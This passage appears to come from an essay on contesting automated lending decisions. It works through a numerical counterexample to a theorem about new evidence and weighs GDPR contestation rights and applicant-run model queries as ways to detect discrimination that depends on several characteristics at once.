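An applicant can also present relevant facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often. The proof holds for a threshold of 50 per cent but not for every threshold. Suppose a lender requires a 75 per cent chance of repayment and approves 100 applicants who each have an 80 per cent chance, and 20 of them default. New evidence then divides the 100 into 50 who are certain to repay and 50 with a 60 per cent chance. The lender now refuses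 the second group, 30 of whom would have repaid, so it makes 30 mistakes instead of 20. The new mistakes may cost the lender less, because a default is usually more expensive than a missed customer. The case for considering new evidence therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the lender and the applicant may disagree about that.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all three kinds of evidence, since it lets them express their point of view and contest a decision. They also recommend letting applicants run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs, as Huang and Grote independently suggest. This would make it harder for a lender to report only the counterfactuals that suit it. But a limited number of queries could miss discrimination that depends on several characteristics at once. A model might reject an applicant it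 would have accepted as a white man, even though changing only race or only sex would not have changed the decision. Checking every combination of ten such characteristics, with one alternative for each, would take 1,023 queries.
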